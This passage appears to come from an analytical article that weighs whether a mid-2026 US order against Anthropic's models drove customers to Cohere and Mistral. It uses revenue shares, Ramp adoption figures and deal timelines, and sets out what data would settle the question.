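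Cohere could have won many customers because of the order without a noticeable effect on Anthropic's accounts. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each spent at least US$100,000 in the year to September, and Cohere has 300 customers in total. Even if all 300 had come from Anthropic, they would equal only about 2.5% of that group.

### Did foreign customers leave?

Foreign customers had the most reason to leave Anthropic. Eastmoney (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reported from the prospectus that about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. No comparable figure for the months after the order appears to be public.

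The quarterly totals still make a mass departure unlikely. Suppose foreign customers also provided a third of revenue in the second quarter, or about US$3.9 billion. For foreign revenue to have fallen in the third quarter, American revenue would have had to grow by more than 70% in three months. Foreign revenue more likely grew too, though it may have grown more slowly than it would have without the order.

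The best monthly evidence comes from Ramp, an American provider of corporate cards and expense software, which counts how many of its business customers pay each AI supplier. Ara Kharazian, the economist who compiles the figures, told TechCrunch in June that the ban would probably help Anthropic. Anthropic's best month for winning business customers had been the one in which the Pentagon called it a supply-chain risk, and he thought a model gained a certain aura when the government called it too dangerous to use. In May, 41% of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic and 39.5% paid OpenAI (Syzov 2026, a Ukrainian version of the TechCrunch report).

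*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Anthropic had reached 44.8% and OpenAI 40.6% by October. Anthropic had widened its lead, but after gaining 2.5 percentage points in May alone, it gained only 3.8 over the next five months, which isn't the boost Kharazian expected. Ramp's sample also grew from about 70,000 businesses to more than 85,000, so small changes may mean little.

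In the October figures, at least half of the businesses that bought AI paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Of all the businesses, 56.8% paid for some AI, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8). Many American companies therefore already had some protection against an order like the one in June, though most had probably signed up with both suppliers for other reasons, such as using one for coding and the other for office work.

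Ramp's figures cover only American businesses (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*), so they can't show what foreign customers did. A Canadian insurer that kept Claude for daily work and installed a Cohere model as a backup would not appear in them. Anthropic's revenue would not reveal the change either, because the insurer would still be a customer. Yet adding a backup is the most sensible response to Frosst's warning, and Pineau said businesses had contacted Cohere to diversify.

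### Plans older than the order

Much of what looks like a response to the order began before it. Cohere and Aleph Alpha had reached terms by April. Cohere's agreement with Bell and its partners came six days after the order, but the companies probably took longer than that to negotiate a US$220 million contract. The European Union published its technological sovereignty package, and Canada published its national AI strategy, only days before Lutnick signed his letter. The order may have helped supporters of these policies win arguments about funding afterwards.

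Ottawa's support for Cohere is older still. The government promised money for the company's computing power in December 2024, and in June 2025 AI minister Evan Solomon told Hemmadi that Canada should be "unapologetic about championing our champions". Solomon also helped arrange Cohere's deal with Bell as a customer. So the government might well have bought shares in Cohere in 2026 even without the ban on Anthropic's models, though perhaps fewer shares.

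Deals that began after June are more likely to have been influenced by the order. In October, Cohere announced its plan to buy the security company AISLE, and Ottawa settled the size of its stake in Cohere. But the timing shows only that the order could have influenced these deals. Cohere already had good reasons to raise money, since it needed chips and faced much richer competitors.

### Mistral's similar pitch

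The French company Mistral makes the same argument as Cohere to many of the same customers, and it also lets them run its models on their own hardware. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told Hemmadi in autumn 2025 that being neither American nor Chinese was an asset. He also said that customers needed to have the "turn off and turn on" button themselves, which is very close to what Frosst said on his panel in May.

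Mistral was winning business with this argument long before the order. By October 2025 its clients included France's defence ministry, the telecoms company Orange, the oil company TotalEnergies and the insurer Axa. It was also working with Singapore's defence ministry to train a model on the country's laws and culture. President Emmanuel Macron had called the heads of large French companies to urge them to buy from Mistral. Cohere had non-binding agreements to test its tools with the Canadian and British governments, and was working with the Korean company LG CNS on a system for South Korea's foreign ministry.

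Some of this demand came from a fear that the United States might cut off access to its technology. Frosst said so in 2025. Defence analysts in some NATO countries worried about a kill switch in American weapons, and European lawmakers and executives had similar fears about AI. This fear was already helping both companies before the order confirmed it.

If the order had a large effect, Mistral's sales should also have grown faster in the summer, especially in Europe. If only Cohere's did, its acquisitions and Ottawa's support would be likelier causes. Both companies are private and don't have to publish quarterly results, so outsiders can't make this comparison properly.

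American companies also compete for these customers. In May 2025, OpenAI started a programme that adapts ChatGPT for individual countries and helps them build or buy computing power. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, defined sovereignty as control over citizens' data and the ability to adapt AI to local languages and culture. That definition omits who can switch the system off, so the June order gave Cohere and Mistral an argument against it. None of the three companies has disclosed how many buyers rejected OpenAI's offer for that reason, so it is unclear whether the argument convinced them.

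### Evidence that would settle it

Cohere could provide the most useful evidence by publishing its new contracts month by month, with renewals and customers gained through acquisitions counted separately. Annual growth of 165% equals about 28% a quarter. If Cohere's quarterly growth was close to 28% before June and 50% afterwards, the order would be a plausible cause of the increase. If it was 28% throughout, the order probably changed little.

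Any rise in Cohere's new customers after June would need to be compared with the change at similar companies that don't sell sovereignty, because demand for AI was growing everywhere. If Cohere went from 10 new customers a month before the order to 16 afterwards, while those companies went from 10 to 13, the order could explain at most about three of Cohere's six extra customers a month. Comparing foreign buyers with American ones would also help, since an American bank has less reason to fear a rule aimed at foreigners.

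Cohere probably also records why customers choose it, as most companies with a sales team do. It could report how many June enquiries led to a contract, how many of those customers mentioned the order, and how many chose a private installation over the hosted service.

Anthropic's accounts, which it must publish regularly now that it is a public company, will provide some evidence. American accounting rules generally require public companies to report domestic and foreign revenue separately. A foreign share well below a third for 2026 would suggest that some customers abroad held back, although faster growth in the United States could produce the same result.

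The full effect may take longer to appear. A hospital or ministry can spend a year choosing a system, testing it and waiting for its current contract to end, so a buyer that decided to switch in June 2026 might not sign with Cohere until mid-2027.
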